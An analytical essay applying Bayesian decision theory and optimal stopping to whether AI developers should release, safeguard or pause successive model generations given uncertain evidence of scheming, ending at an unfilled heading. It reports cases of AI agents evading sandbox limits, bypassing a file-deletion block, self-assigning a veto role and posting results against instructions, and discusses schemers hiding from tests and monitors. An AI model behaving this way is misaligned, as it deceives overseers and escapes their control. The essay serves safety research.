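# Deciding generation by generation: the value of evidence about AI scheming when each new model brings another choice

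## The choice that returns with each new model

In AI safety, scheming means that an AI system knowingly and covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend, while appearing to comply. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build models in successive generations, each usually more capable than the last. A developer that takes scheming seriously must therefore decide repeatedly, as new test results and user reports come in, whether to continue, continue with added protection, or pause.

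The evidence is seldom conclusive when the decision is due. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey that more than 100 experts helped guide, calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early can entrench ineffective measures, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm.

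### What scheming is and what would indicate it

Ordinary failures of AI models do not meet the definition of scheming. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes in his report *Scheming AIs* (2023) that neither deception nor goal misgeneralization amounts to scheming on its own. Goal misgeneralization means that a model learns an aim in training that differs from the intended one in new situations. A chatbot that invents a reference deceives its user but may have no hidden aim, and a model with the wrong aim may pursue it openly. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) requires three conditions together: the system's objectives differ from the intended ones, it conceals them from human oversight, and it carries out multi-step plans to achieve them.

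Some writers define scheming more narrowly. In *Testing for Scheming with Model Deletion*, the blogger guive adapts Carlsmith's definition and reserves the word for a model that deliberately manipulates its own training to gain power later. Others define it more broadly. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) count any covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and use a separate label, "scheming-related", for behaviour that is only covert or only misaligned. A probability of scheming means little unless the reader knows which definition it uses.

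It also matters whether a study measures what a model can do or what it tends to do. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique that compares research on AI scheming to the earlier search for language in apes, splits the claim that a model is scheming into parts: the model has goals that diverge from human ones, it tends to pursue them unprompted, and it knows of the divergence and hides it. It is easy to mistake evidence of one part for evidence of the whole claim.

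An indicator is a measurable result that is more likely if models scheme than if they do not. Indicators come in three kinds:

- Abilities that scheming requires. Example: a model can distinguish a test from real use.
- Behaviour in tests. Example, from the instructions to annotators in *SchemeArena* (2026), a test suite for AI agents: an agent proposes a new "Security Officer" role with a veto over all changes to a system, and gives the role to itself.
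- Incidents in real use. Example, from the transcripts that Shaffer Shane and colleagues gathered on the social network X: coding agents got round a block on deleting files, and important files were lost.

### Continue, add safeguards, or pause

OpenAI recently used all three options with one model. According to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company gave some staff access to a model that could work on its own for very long periods. The model behaved in unwanted ways that the existing tests had not caught, including working around the limits of its closed environment. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model further. It also added a monitor that reviews a whole run of actions and can halt it, and then restored limited use.

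Each option has drawbacks. A developer that simply continues loses the chance to correct the model while few people depend on it. Bengio and colleagues note that repairs after deployment disrupt the operations that have come to rely on the model. Safeguards cost money and disrupt work. OpenAI made the first version of its monitor deliberately conservative and has since been tuning it to interrupt less. Safeguards also leave some risk. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions but still missed some, all of which OpenAI judged to be of low severity.

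A pause delays whatever good the next model would have done, forgoes whatever the developer would have learned by using it, and may hand market share to less cautious rivals. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, adds that restraint can unwisely cede ground to authoritarian states. He still thinks the case for being able to pause if stronger evidence arrives is quite strong.

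These losses differ in how far a later decision can undo them. A developer can end a pause at any time, but it does not regain the lost months or any lead that rivals have closed in the meantime. It can withdraw a model it hosts itself, but it cannot recall model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, once others have downloaded them. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of when to release weights, lists several options between full release and none, such as hosted access and early release to selected users. It recommends that every release memorandum define what would reopen the decision. OpenAI's case also included a small irreversible step. The model posted a result on a public site against its instructions, and competitors in a public contest had built on it by the time the company took the entry down. That result mattered little, but *Assessing the Empirical Evidence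 for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes a far more serious loss, that of human control over AI, as potentially irreversible.

The choice can also arise before a model exists. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was holding back its largest planned training run while it used smaller ones to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". How much money or delay such evidence is worth to a developer depends on how far it can change the developer's beliefs and whether that change would lead the developer to act differently.

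### How far one result moves a probability

Bayes' rule gives the first of these from three numbers. The prior is the probability of scheming before the test. The sensitivity is the probability that the indicator is positive when the model schemes, and the false-alarm rate is the probability that the indicator is positive when the model does not scheme.

Take a prior of 10 percent, a sensitivity of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, and picture 1,000 models to which these figures apply. One hundred of them scheme, and the test flags 60. Nine hundred do not scheme, and the test flags 90 of those as well. Of the 150 flagged models, 60 scheme, which is 40 percent. Of the 850 that pass, 40 scheme, which is 4.7 percent. In symbols, for the positive result:

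P(schemes | positive) = (0.10 × 0.6) / (0.10 × 0.6 + 0.90 × 0.1) = 0.06 / 0.15 = 0.40

A positive result quadruples the probability that the model is scheming, from 10 to 40 percent, but the model is still more likely than not to be honest. A negative result roughly halves the probability. Weighted by how often each result occurs, the two new probabilities must average to the original 10 percent, so nobody can expect a fair test to be reassuring on average.

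The likelihood ratio gives the same answer more quickly. It is how many times more probable a result is if the model schemes than if it does not. For the positive result it is 0.6 / 0.1 = 6, so the prior odds of 1 to 9 become 6 to 9, which is again 40 percent. For the negative result it is 0.4 / 0.9, or about 0.44. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. guive gives the simplest example, which is asking a model whether it is scheming, since a schemer and a non-schemer both have good reason to answer no. More elaborate tests can have the same problem, because a schemer that suspects it is being observed will behave well for as long as it expects to gain by it.

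Different kinds of indicator produce different errors. Nearly every schemer would need certain abilities, but many honest, capable models will have them too. If an ability test has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.8, a positive result raises a 10 percent probability of scheming only to 11.7 percent, while a negative result lowers it to 2.7 percent, so the test is useful mainly for ruling scheming out. Behaviour in tests can mislead in both directions, because a schemer may hide and a harmless model may play along with a scenario that invites bad conduct. Incidents in real use don't depend on an artificial setting, but researchers learn of them only when somebody notices them, and users are least likely to notice the best-hidden scheming.

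All these figures are illustrative, and the prior has the least support. Published gradings of the evidence do not provide it. Uuk and colleagues call loss of control "weakly plausible" to rate the strength and direction of the studies behind the claim, and they say the label is not an estimate of probability.

### What a test is worth

The value of information is the expected gain from choosing after seeing a test result rather than before. It equals the expected payoff of taking the best action for each possible result, averaged over the results, minus the expected payoff of the best action without the test.

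Suppose pausing is worth 0, and continuing is worth 10 if the model does not scheme and −40 if it does. At a 10 percent probability of scheming, continuing has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5, so a developer without a test continues. A positive result raises the probability to 40 percent and lowers the expected value to 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 40 = −10, so pausing is better. After a negative result, the developer still continues. The test therefore changes the choice only in the 15 percent of cases where it is positive, and avoids an expected loss of 10 each time. It is worth 0.15 × 10 = 1.5, before subtracting the cost of running it. A perfect test would be worth 4, because it would remove the whole expected loss of 0.1 × 40, and no evidence about this one choice can be worth more.

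A test's value changes considerably with the loss, even if its accuracy stays the same. The break-even probability in the table is the probability at which continuing and pausing are equally good.

| Loss if the model schemes | Break-even probability | Choice without the test | After a positive (40%) | After a negative (4.7%) | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | Continue | Continue | Continue | 0 |
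| 40 | 20% | Continue | Pause | Continue | 1.5 |
| 100 | 9.1% | Pause | Pause | Continue | 4.1 |
| 300 | 3.2% | Pause | Pause | Pause | 0 |

The test has no value in the top and bottom rows, even though it moves the developer's beliefs just as far there as in the other rows. The developer would take the same action after any result, so its expected payoff is the same as without the test. The test is worth most in the third row, where the prior is close to the break-even point and the developer was nearly indifferent before testing.

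Safeguards also change the value of a test. If the loss from a schemer is again 40, and safeguards reduce it to 10 while lowering the gain from an honest model to 8, then using them is the best choice at a 10 percent probability of scheming, worth 7.2 − 1 = 6.2. The developer would keep them after a positive result and could drop them after a negative one, so the test is worth about 0.4 instead of 1.5. Safeguards can therefore partly substitute for knowing whether a model is a schemer, but only if they work against a schemer, which would be looking for ways around them.

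The analysis comes from business statistics. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), Raiffa and Schlaifer distinguished terminal analysis, which means choosing an action after seeing a result, from preposterior analysis, which means valuing an experiment before running it by working out the best response to each possible result. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) became the standard reference for treating that value as a price worth paying for information.

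*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) applies the principle to AI testing. It advises designers of safety tests to identify the decision a test will inform before choosing threats, abilities and thresholds. This advice is hard to follow. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, acknowledges on its *All Science Papers* page that it struggles to draw clear real-world recommendations from its own results. Even a well-designed test doesn't help if other priorities override an accurate finding, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns can happen.

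### Making a model safer and finding out how safe it is

*Paths and waystations in AI safety* distinguishes two products of safety work: safety progress, the ability to develop new levels of capability safely, and risk evaluation, the ability to track and forecast how much risk a given development involves. The value of information measures only what risk evaluation contributes. Carlsmith compares AI development to an expedition into a dark cave with patches of toxic slime on its walls. Safety progress is a heat-lamp that melts the slime, and risk evaluation is a flashlight that shows where it is. A third ability, capability restraint, is the ability to stand still until the way is clear.

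In the worked example, with the loss at 40, a training method that halved the probability of scheming from 10 to 5 percent would raise the value of continuing without a test from 5 to 7.5. It would also lower the test's value from 1.5 to about 0.25, because the test would be less likely to find scheming.

Carlsmith grants that the two overlap, and OpenAI's episode supports this, since the same failures supplied both new tests and material for retraining. The overlap is risky because a developer that trains a model until a warning sign disappears may have removed the scheming or only the sign. If only the sign is gone, the test's sensitivity falls, and once it has dropped from 0.6 to the false-alarm rate of 0.1, the test provides no information. OpenAI found that better scores on tests built from real incidents were associated with safer behaviour in use, which suggests that its retraining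 removed more than the sign, though the evidence is the company's own and comes from one model.

The arithmetic so far assumes one choice, a fixed loss, and a test that the developer can run whatever it decides. None of these assumptions holds for a series of models. OpenAI saw its model's failures because it had put the model to use. A company that had held the model back would have learned about them some other way, later, or not at all. How should a developer choose, and what is a piece of evidence worth, when the decision recurs, the stakes rise with capability, and today's choice determines what anyone can learn tomorrow?

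## What an observation is worth when more choices follow

A test result that could not change a developer's current choice has value only if it might change a later one. Its value today therefore depends on what the developer would do later after each possible result. Problems of this kind belong to optimal stopping, the branch of decision theory about when to end a process that keeps producing evidence. The usual method is backward induction, which starts with the last choice and works back to the present.

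### Backward induction

At the last generation, the developer has no later choices to consider, so it takes the action with the highest expected payoff. The best action depends on the probability of scheming the developer holds by then. It cannot know that probability today, so it works out the best action and its expected payoff for every probability from 0 to 1. It can then treat the choice one generation earlier as a single choice, because each action brings an immediate payoff and leads to one or more possible beliefs whose value it has already calculated. It repeats this step until it reaches the present.

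The value at generation n with belief p is therefore the best, over the available actions, of the immediate expected payoff plus the discounted expected value at generation n + 1 after updating. In symbols:

V_n(p) = max over a of { r_n(a, p) + δ × E[ V_{n+1}(p′) | a, p ] }

Here a is the action, and r_n(a, p) is its expected payoff in this generation, which is (1 − p) times the payoff from an honest model plus p times the payoff from a schemer. The updated belief p′ comes from Bayes' rule, and E is the average over the possible results. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on payoffs one generation later. After the last generation, V is 0.

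The action enters the formula twice, because it earns an immediate payoff and also determines what the developer observes before the next choice. A developer that compares only immediate payoffs ignores what it would learn from each action.

The same kind of recursion appears in the design of AI agents. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) considers an agent that can act on a stored piece of information, abstain for a fixed penalty, or accept a penalty to make a query and then decide again with an updated belief. The paper uses the exact solution only as a reference for evaluation, and the agent follows a different policy. An exact solution covers every possible record of results, and with two possible results per generation there are 1,024 records after ten generations. The agent's problem is easier than a model developer's in one respect, because its queries are separate from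 the risky act, while a developer's most informative query may be the release of the model.

### Two generations and one indicator

Suppose a developer will train two generations of models. Its methods produce schemers in both generations or in neither, and the developer puts the probability of scheming at 10 percent. For each generation, it can release the model without safeguards, release it with safeguards, or pause. Releasing an honest model without safeguards has a payoff of 1, and releasing a schemer without safeguards has a payoff of −L.

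| Action | Payoff if the model does not scheme | Payoff if it schemes |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 1 | −L |
| Release with safeguards | 0.7 | −0.2L |
| Pause | 0 | 0 |

Safeguards thus reduce the benefit by 30 percent and the loss by 80 percent. Generation 2 is more capable and has an L of 50. The L of generation 1 is unspecified for now. The only evidence is the indicator from the earlier example, which has a sensitivity of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1. It comes from the use of generation 1, so the developer sees it only after releasing that model, with or without safeguards. Nobody notices any harm from generation 1 before the developer decides about generation 2. There is no discounting (δ = 1).

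Backward induction begins with generation 2. At a probability p of scheming, the expected payoffs are:

- Release: (1 − p) − 50p = 1 − 51p
- Release with safeguards: 0.7(1 − p) − 10p = 0.7 − 10.7p
- Pause: 0

Release without safeguards is best when p is below about 0.7 percent. Release with safeguards is best from there up to 6.5 percent, and pausing is best above that. The next table applies these thresholds to the beliefs the developer may hold when it makes the second choice.

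| Evidence from generation 1 | Probability of scheming | Release | Release with safeguards | Best choice for generation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, because the developer paused | 10% | −4.1 | −0.37 | Pause |
| Negative result | 4.7% | −1.4 | 0.196 | Release with safeguards |
| Positive result | 40% | −19.4 | −3.58 | Pause |

Without an observation, the developer pauses generation 2 and gets 0. With one, it releases with safeguards after a negative result, which has a probability of 0.85, and pauses after a positive one. This plan is worth 0.85 × 0.196 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.167. The observation is also worth 0.167, because the developer would get 0 without it.

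The figure is a small difference between two larger ones. Honest models that pass add 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.567, and schemers that pass subtract 0.1 × 0.4 × 10 = 0.4. The gain here comes entirely from releasing honest models that the developer would otherwise have held back, because after a positive result the developer pauses, as it would have done anyway.

### A first release that loses by itself

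Judged alone, releasing generation 1 with safeguards is worth 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.1 × 0.2L = 0.63 − 0.02L, which is positive only if L is below 31.5. What the developer learns from the release adds 0.167, so the total is 0.797 − 0.02L, which is positive as long as L is below about 39.9.

When L is between 31.5 and 39.9, releasing generation 1 with safeguards has a negative expected payoff by itself but is worth doing for the evidence. If L is 35, for example, the release has an expected payoff of −0.07, and the better choice it allows for generation 2 is worth 0.167, for a total of 0.097. A developer that judged each generation separately would pause both times and get 0.

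The evidence is no reason to remove the safeguards, because either release produces the same indicator. Releasing without safeguards is better than releasing with them only if L is below about 3.4, and the later choice doesn't change that boundary. It would if safeguards blocked the behaviour the developer hoped to observe.

Economists have studied this trade-off for decades and call it experimentation. Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, describe a firm that does not know the demand for its product. It can charge a price that does not maximise today's expected profit, because sales at that price reveal more about demand. The information costs the firm some profit in the first period but lets it set a better price in the second. In the AI example with L at 35, the amount given up is 0.07 and the information is worth 0.167.

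Better evidence can justify more early risk. A perfect indicator would let the developer release every honest generation 2 without safeguards, for an expected payoff of 0.9, and would raise the limit on generation 1's L from 39.9 to 76.5. Discounting lowers the limit. With the original indicator and a δ of 0.9, the observation is worth 0.15 today, and the limit falls from 39.9 to 39.

A longer series also raises the limit. For example, a third generation could have the same payoffs as generation 2, and releasing generation 2 could provide another reading of the indicator. If the two readings are independent given the truth about scheming, the later choices are worth 0.517 and the limit on generation 1's L rises to about 57. If the new reading repeats the old one, they are worth 0.334 and the limit is about 48. The second case may be closer to the truth for schemers, since a model that conceals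 itself may well have a successor that does so in the same way. In both cases, the prospect of many later models makes a larger early gamble look reasonable, which is a strong reason to check the calculation's assumptions.

### Beliefs at which the indicator matters

The value of 0.167 depends on the developer's starting probability of 10 percent. The table varies only that probability and keeps the payoffs of generation 2 and the accuracy of the indicator fixed.

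| Probability of scheming beforehand | Choice without the indicator | After a negative | After a positive | Value of the indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Release | Release | Release | 0 |
| 1% | Safeguards | Release | Safeguards | 0.107 |
| 2% | Safeguards | Safeguards | Pause | 0.051 |
| 6.5% | Safeguards | Safeguards | Pause | 0.325 |
| 10% | Pause | Safeguards | Pause | 0.167 |
| 15% | Pause | Pause | Pause | 0 |

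The value peaks near each of the two thresholds, at 0.7 and 6.5 percent, and dips in between. It is zero below about 0.12 percent and above 13.6 percent.

So an optimist who puts the probability of scheming at 0.1 percent and a pessimist who puts it at 15 percent can agree on how accurate the indicator is, and also agree that it isn't worth obtaining. The pessimist still thinks the model is much more likely to be honest. But with a loss of 50 at stake, one negative result does not justify release, because it lowers the probability only to about 7 percent, which is still above the threshold. A second independent negative result would lower it to about 3 percent, and release with safeguards would then be best. A reading that is worthless to the pessimist on its own can therefore have value as part of a series.

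### When a little evidence is worth nothing

With the prior back at 10 percent and the false-alarm rate still at 0.1, an indicator with a lower sensitivity, between 0.1 and about 0.43, still provides some information. But a negative result doesn't lower the probability of scheming enough to permit release, so the developer pauses whatever the result and the indicator is worth nothing. Its value starts to rise only when its sensitivity exceeds about 0.43.

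Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved a general result of this kind in 1984, showing that under certain conditions the first small amount of information has zero marginal value. In Chade and Schlee's restatement, information is measured on a scale that starts at zero, where the signal is pure noise. The result holds if the probability of each signal changes smoothly as information increases from zero, and if the best decision is the same for every signal at zero and changes continuously from there. Under these conditions, if information is useful at all, it must show increasing returns over some range, where each further amount adds more value than the last.

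In practice, a buyer buys no information until the price is low enough and then buys a substantial quantity at once, whereas purchases of ordinary goods tend to grow gradually as the price falls. Chade and Schlee add that people also tend to specialise in producing information.

Weak tests can also be worth nothing individually but something together. An indicator with a sensitivity of 0.4 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 is just too weak to be worth anything at a prior of 10 percent. Two independent readings are worth 0.15 together, because two negatives lower the probability of scheming to 4.7 percent. A developer that valued each reading separately would turn down both. This mistake is easy to make when each reading comes from a different model generation, because the developer has to decide whether the first reading is worthwhile before it can be sure that a second will follow.

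The theorem has exceptions. Chade and Schlee point out that a small amount of information can have positive marginal value if the decision maker is initially indifferent between two actions. In the example, this indifference occurs at exactly 6.5 percent, where the slightest bad news makes a pause the better choice. For cases without such indifference, De Lara and Gilotte (2007) found a condition for zero marginal value that depends only on the information, not on the decision maker's preferences, in *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*.

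The result also depends on how we measure "a little" information. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, measures information by how far it is expected to move beliefs, and lets the decision maker choose the most useful test of a given size. The first small amount of information then always has positive marginal value, but it almost never does if the decision maker gets the least useful test of each size.

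The difference depends on whether a test reveals a lot about a few models or a little about every model. Suppose an inspection could prove honesty for 5 percent of honest models and was uninformative about the rest. A developer that puts the probability of scheming at 10 percent would release the models it cleared, so the inspection would be worth 0.9 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.045. An indicator that shifts the probability slightly for every model may be worth nothing. An inspection that occasionally proved scheming would also be worthless to this developer, because it already intends to pause. At a prior of 5 percent the reverse holds, because the developer intends to release with safeguards and occasional proof of scheming would let it avoid a loss. Nobody has an inspection that proves honesty, but the comparison suggests developing tests that could change a developer's plan, by showing honesty if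 it is inclined to pause or scheming if it is inclined to release.

### Good's theorem

An observation may be worth nothing, but a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good states that, for a single rational agent, making a free observation before choosing never lowers expected utility. Good published the theorem in 1967 in a note titled *On the Principle of Total Evidence*.

The proof rests on a simple comparison. An agent that chooses without looking must take the one action that does best on average over all the possible results. An agent that looks first can take the best action for each result. In symbols, with e for a result and u(a) for the utility of action a:

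Σ P(e) × max over a of E[u(a) | e] ≥ max over a of Σ P(e) × E[u(a) | e]

The left side is at least as large as the right because the informed agent could take the uninformed agent's action whatever it saw. The two sides are equal only when the same action is best for every result. In the worked example, the left side is 0.167 and the right side is 0.

The idea is older than Good's note. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces it to an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey and to a 1931 paper in which the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson compared repeated bets made with more and with less information. Leonard Savage proved it in 1954, within the theory of expected utility that Good later used.

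Ahmed and Salow note in *Don't Look Now* that evidence is "free" only if getting it takes no money or time and forgoes no other opportunities. In the two-generation example, the indicator is free only if the developer would have released generation 1 with safeguards anyway. When L is above 31.5, the developer must accept an expected loss on that release to get the indicator, and when L is above 39.9, that loss is greater than the indicator's value.

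An observation must also leave the thing observed unchanged. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check, so it is used up when he needs it. In a milder case from Pruss (2026), starting a car provides information but uses some of the petrol on which a later bet depends. Releasing a model can likewise change what the next choice is worth, for instance by prompting a rival to speed up. Training a model on its test failures also changes the model that was tested.

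The theorem also assumes that the agent will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action, and that it knows in advance it will do both. A developer that expects to release generation 2 even after a positive result cannot count the 0.167 as a benefit of releasing generation 1. The guarantee also holds only when the expected payoff is calculated with the agent's own probabilities. If schemers hide so well that the true sensitivity is 0.1, a developer that still believes it is 0.6 will follow the same plan, and its true expected payoff from generation 2 will be −0.33, which is worse than pausing without looking.

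Philosophers disagree about how much of the theorem holds outside these conditions. Wheeler holds that the supposed exceptions all contain a hidden downside to learning, which should be weighed against the better choice that learning allows. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, considers the conclusion plainly false as a general claim. In one of his cases, a reader can learn who the villain of a crime novel is before choosing between that novel and a biography. Wheeler could count the spoiled suspense as a downside, but Schwarz argues that the problem is in the proof itself, because the reader learns both who the villain is and that she knows it, and Good's mathematics represents only the first.

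Ahmed and Salow describe a case in which looking is itself misleading. A clock has 60 unmarked positions, and a glance can place the hand only to within one position on either side. If the hand is at an odd position, two of the three remaining candidates are even, so the glance supports "even"; if it is at an even position, the glance supports "odd". Someone who will bet on whether the position is odd or even should therefore not look first. The case works only if the observer cannot tell exactly what evidence the glance provided, which other philosophers dispute. Ahmed and Salow conclude that looking is rational only when it is a way to make one's act depend on the answer to a question.

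Good's theorem has two further limits, which depend on the theory of choice. It fails in evidential decision theory, which values an act by what it would indicate as well as by what it would cause. In Skyrms's example, an agent refuses a free look into a box because accepting would be a sign that the box is empty. The second limit is more relevant to AI developers. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, show that the theorem does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs under the plausible existing rules for such agents. A developer has imprecise beliefs if it can say only that the probability of scheming is between 1 and 20 percent.

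The restriction to a single agent matters most when the party that chooses does not bear the full loss. Suppose the developer bears only a tenth of the loss from generation 2, so it acts as if L were 5, while L for society is still 50. Without the indicator, it would release with safeguards. With the indicator, it releases without safeguards after a negative result and still releases with safeguards after a positive one. Its own expected payoff rises from 0.53 to 0.61, as the theorem requires, but society's falls from −0.37 to −1.73. More evidence is therefore reliably good for society only if whoever acts on it has roughly society's stakes. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models the regulation of such a company, which may not take full account of harm to others and may know more than its regulator.

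### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that either both generations scheme or neither does, but a more capable model might scheme even though its predecessor did not. Suppose there is some chance that the two generations are unrelated in this respect, in which case generation 2 has a 10 percent probability of scheming whatever the indicator showed. If the chance that they are unrelated exceeds about 35 percent, a negative result on generation 1 no longer brings the probability for generation 2 below the 6.5 percent threshold, and the observation is worth nothing. The argument for releasing a model in order to learn from it therefore depends on that model's behaviour being a good guide to the next one's.

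More seriously, both the recursion and the worked example leave out a catastrophe that ends the sequence, because they let the developer go on to the next choice whatever happened before. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) observes that nearly all of learning theory similarly assumes that a learner can recover from any error. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, argues that irreparable errors undermine the familiar advice to be optimistic about untried options. His algorithm abstains unless it can guarantee that a mistake would not be catastrophic.

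The possibility of such an ending changes both the value of evidence and the size of the loss. At a prior of 5 percent, the developer in the example would release generation 2 with safeguards anyway, and the indicator is worth 0.23 because a positive result averts a loss. If a scheming generation 1 had an even chance of ending the sequence before the second choice, half of those warnings would come too late, and the indicator's value would fall to 0.08. L for generation 1 would also have to include the lost value of all later generations.

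The single figure L does not show when the danger arises. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models catastrophe as a hazard, the chance per month that it happens if it has not happened already. A hazard of 1 percent a month gives a probability of about 11 percent over a year. Gan separates state hazard, which builds up for as long as a model of a given capability is in use, from step hazard, which comes from advancing to a stronger model. A pause in development removes step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues, so the payoff of 0 for pausing is correct only if no dangerous model is already in use. Gan's model also includes a stock of safety knowledge that lowers the hazard of every later model, though this knowledge may lose some of its value as capability grows. The example has no such stock, and its safeguards are no better for generation 2 than for generation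 1.

Finally, the example lets the developer learn only by releasing a model, and treats each release as a separate event. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, evidence comes both from scaling a technology up and from the passage of time, and a company cannot scale it back down. Scaling slowly therefore has option value, because the company can still stop at a low level if it gets bad news. A developer that could learn during a pause would have less reason to accept a loss on generation 1 to gain the 0.167, and no reason if waiting would provide the same evidence with a smaller loss.

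## The case for building the next model and learning from it

A pause can replace a release only if researchers can learn what they need from existing models. Those who want to build the next model doubt this is possible. Scheming requires abilities that weaker models may lack, so researchers who study only weaker models may find no scheming even if later models scheme. As a small example, the faults of OpenAI's long-running model appeared only in use. Gaining evidence that comes only from building or using a more capable model is called learning by doing.

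The view also holds that mistakes with early models do limited harm. *AI Safety*, by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, describes the usual fear that an AI with superhuman capacities could pursue any goal it had, including one that required destroying humanity. A model without such capacities can still do damage, but people can probably recover from it and learn from it. If L for generation 1 in the two-generation example is only 5, releasing that model with safeguards is worth 0.53 by itself and about 0.70 with the evidence included, so the developer has little reason to hold back.

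Finally, delay also does harm. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) models this harm formally. He counts only the interests of people alive today, which philosophers call a person-affecting standpoint, and leaves possible future generations for later work. He notes that about 170,000 people die every day, and that a superintelligence that worked as intended might cure diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares building one to having risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal.

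### How long to wait

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would cut mortality to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, or when x is below 97 percent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

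He then lets the developer wait while safety work lowers the risk. Let p₀ be the risk of launching today, r the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it, m₀ the present yearly mortality (1/40) and m₁ the mortality after a successful launch (1/1,400). The waiting time that gives people the most expected years of life is:

t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀ (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once. With an initial risk of 50 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year (r = 0.105), the best wait is 9.4 years, by which time the risk has fallen to 18.6 percent. That threshold doesn't depend on the initial risk. Above it, another year of safety work saves more expected life than is lost to ordinary deaths that year, and below it, the work saves less. The formula is therefore a stopping rule. A developer who repeated the calculation every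 year would not get the same delay each time and never launch, as one reader of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* feared, because the risk keeps falling towards a fixed threshold.

Bostrom also adds a 3 percent discount rate, a doubling in the quality of life after success, and a moderate aversion to gambling with one's lifespan. The best wait in the same case becomes 8.4 years, and the risk at launch becomes 20.6 percent. If the initial risk is 5 percent, he finds it best to launch immediately.

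### Fast to the capability, then a pause

This calculation uses the same 10 percent rate of safety progress every year. Bostrom thinks the rate would change sharply once the system existed, and he divides the time before launch into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until AGI (artificial general intelligence, which he chooses not to define precisely) is technically ready to deploy. Phase 2 is a deliberate pause before full deployment.

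In Phase 1, researchers have only precursor systems and theory. In Phase 2, they can run the real system in a confined environment, probe how it fails, build oversight for it, and use its abilities to speed up their work. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" from this, followed by diminishing returns as researchers solve the easier problems. In his scenarios, risk falls at 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years of Phase 2, at 25 percent a year for the next year, at 5 or 10 percent a year for five years, and at 2 percent a year after that. Risk therefore falls by 48 percent in the first 1.3 years. At 5 percent a year, the same reduction would take more than 12 years.

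The best pause is usually short under these assumptions. If Phase 1 lasts five years and safety work reduces risk by 10 percent a year during that time, the best pause is 1.5 months for a risk of 5 percent at the start of Phase 1, 3.6 months for 20 percent, 1.3 years for 50 percent and 4.9 years for 99 percent. Bostrom also considers what happens if the decision maker can shorten Phase 1. If Phase 1 would otherwise last five years, with safety work reducing risk by 5 percent a year from an initial 50 percent, the best plan is to skip Phase 1 entirely, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. He summarizes his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that the decision maker should move quickly through Phase 1 and then pause.

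The advice depends on the windfall, and Bostrom gives reasons to expect one but doesn't measure its size. Many of his best pauses last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the points at which he assumes progress slows. If safety work went no faster in Phase 2 than in Phase 1, the only reason to hurry through Phase 1 would be to launch earlier. OpenAI's experience with its long-running model supports the general idea, but it doesn't establish whether the first few months with a far more capable system would remove 30 percent of the risk or 3 percent.

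The argument also requires Phase 2 to be a real pause. In Bostrom's main calculation, the new system can cause a catastrophe only at launch. Yet OpenAI's model posted a result on a public site against its instructions while only some staff had access to the model. Bostrom considers a Phase 2 in which the world becomes more dangerous, and finds that doubling ordinary mortality shortens the best pause. But a risk from the confined system itself would be a reason against building it as well as against prolonging the pause.

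Bostrom finds a pause relatively attractive if the leading developer uses up some of its own lead, because this needs no new enforcement body and ends when a rival catches up. But he says current leads are only a few months, so a pause of 1.3 years would need rivals or governments to agree. He lists many ways that could go wrong. For example, work could move to less scrupulous developers or to the military, or a temporary ban could become permanent. If hardware and algorithms kept improving during a ban, the eventual jump in capability could be larger and more dangerous, and people would have had less practice living with weaker systems. Bostrom gives no probabilities for these outcomes, and he says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

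For a series of model generations, the most useful part of his argument is that it separates building a model from releasing it. In the two-generation example, the developer had to release generation 1 to learn anything about generation 2. If the developer could instead build generation 2 and take an equally accurate reading from it before release, the reading would still be worth 0.167, and the developer would not have to risk a loss on generation 1. How closely the two generations resembled each other would also no longer matter.

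### A launch policy that responds to tests

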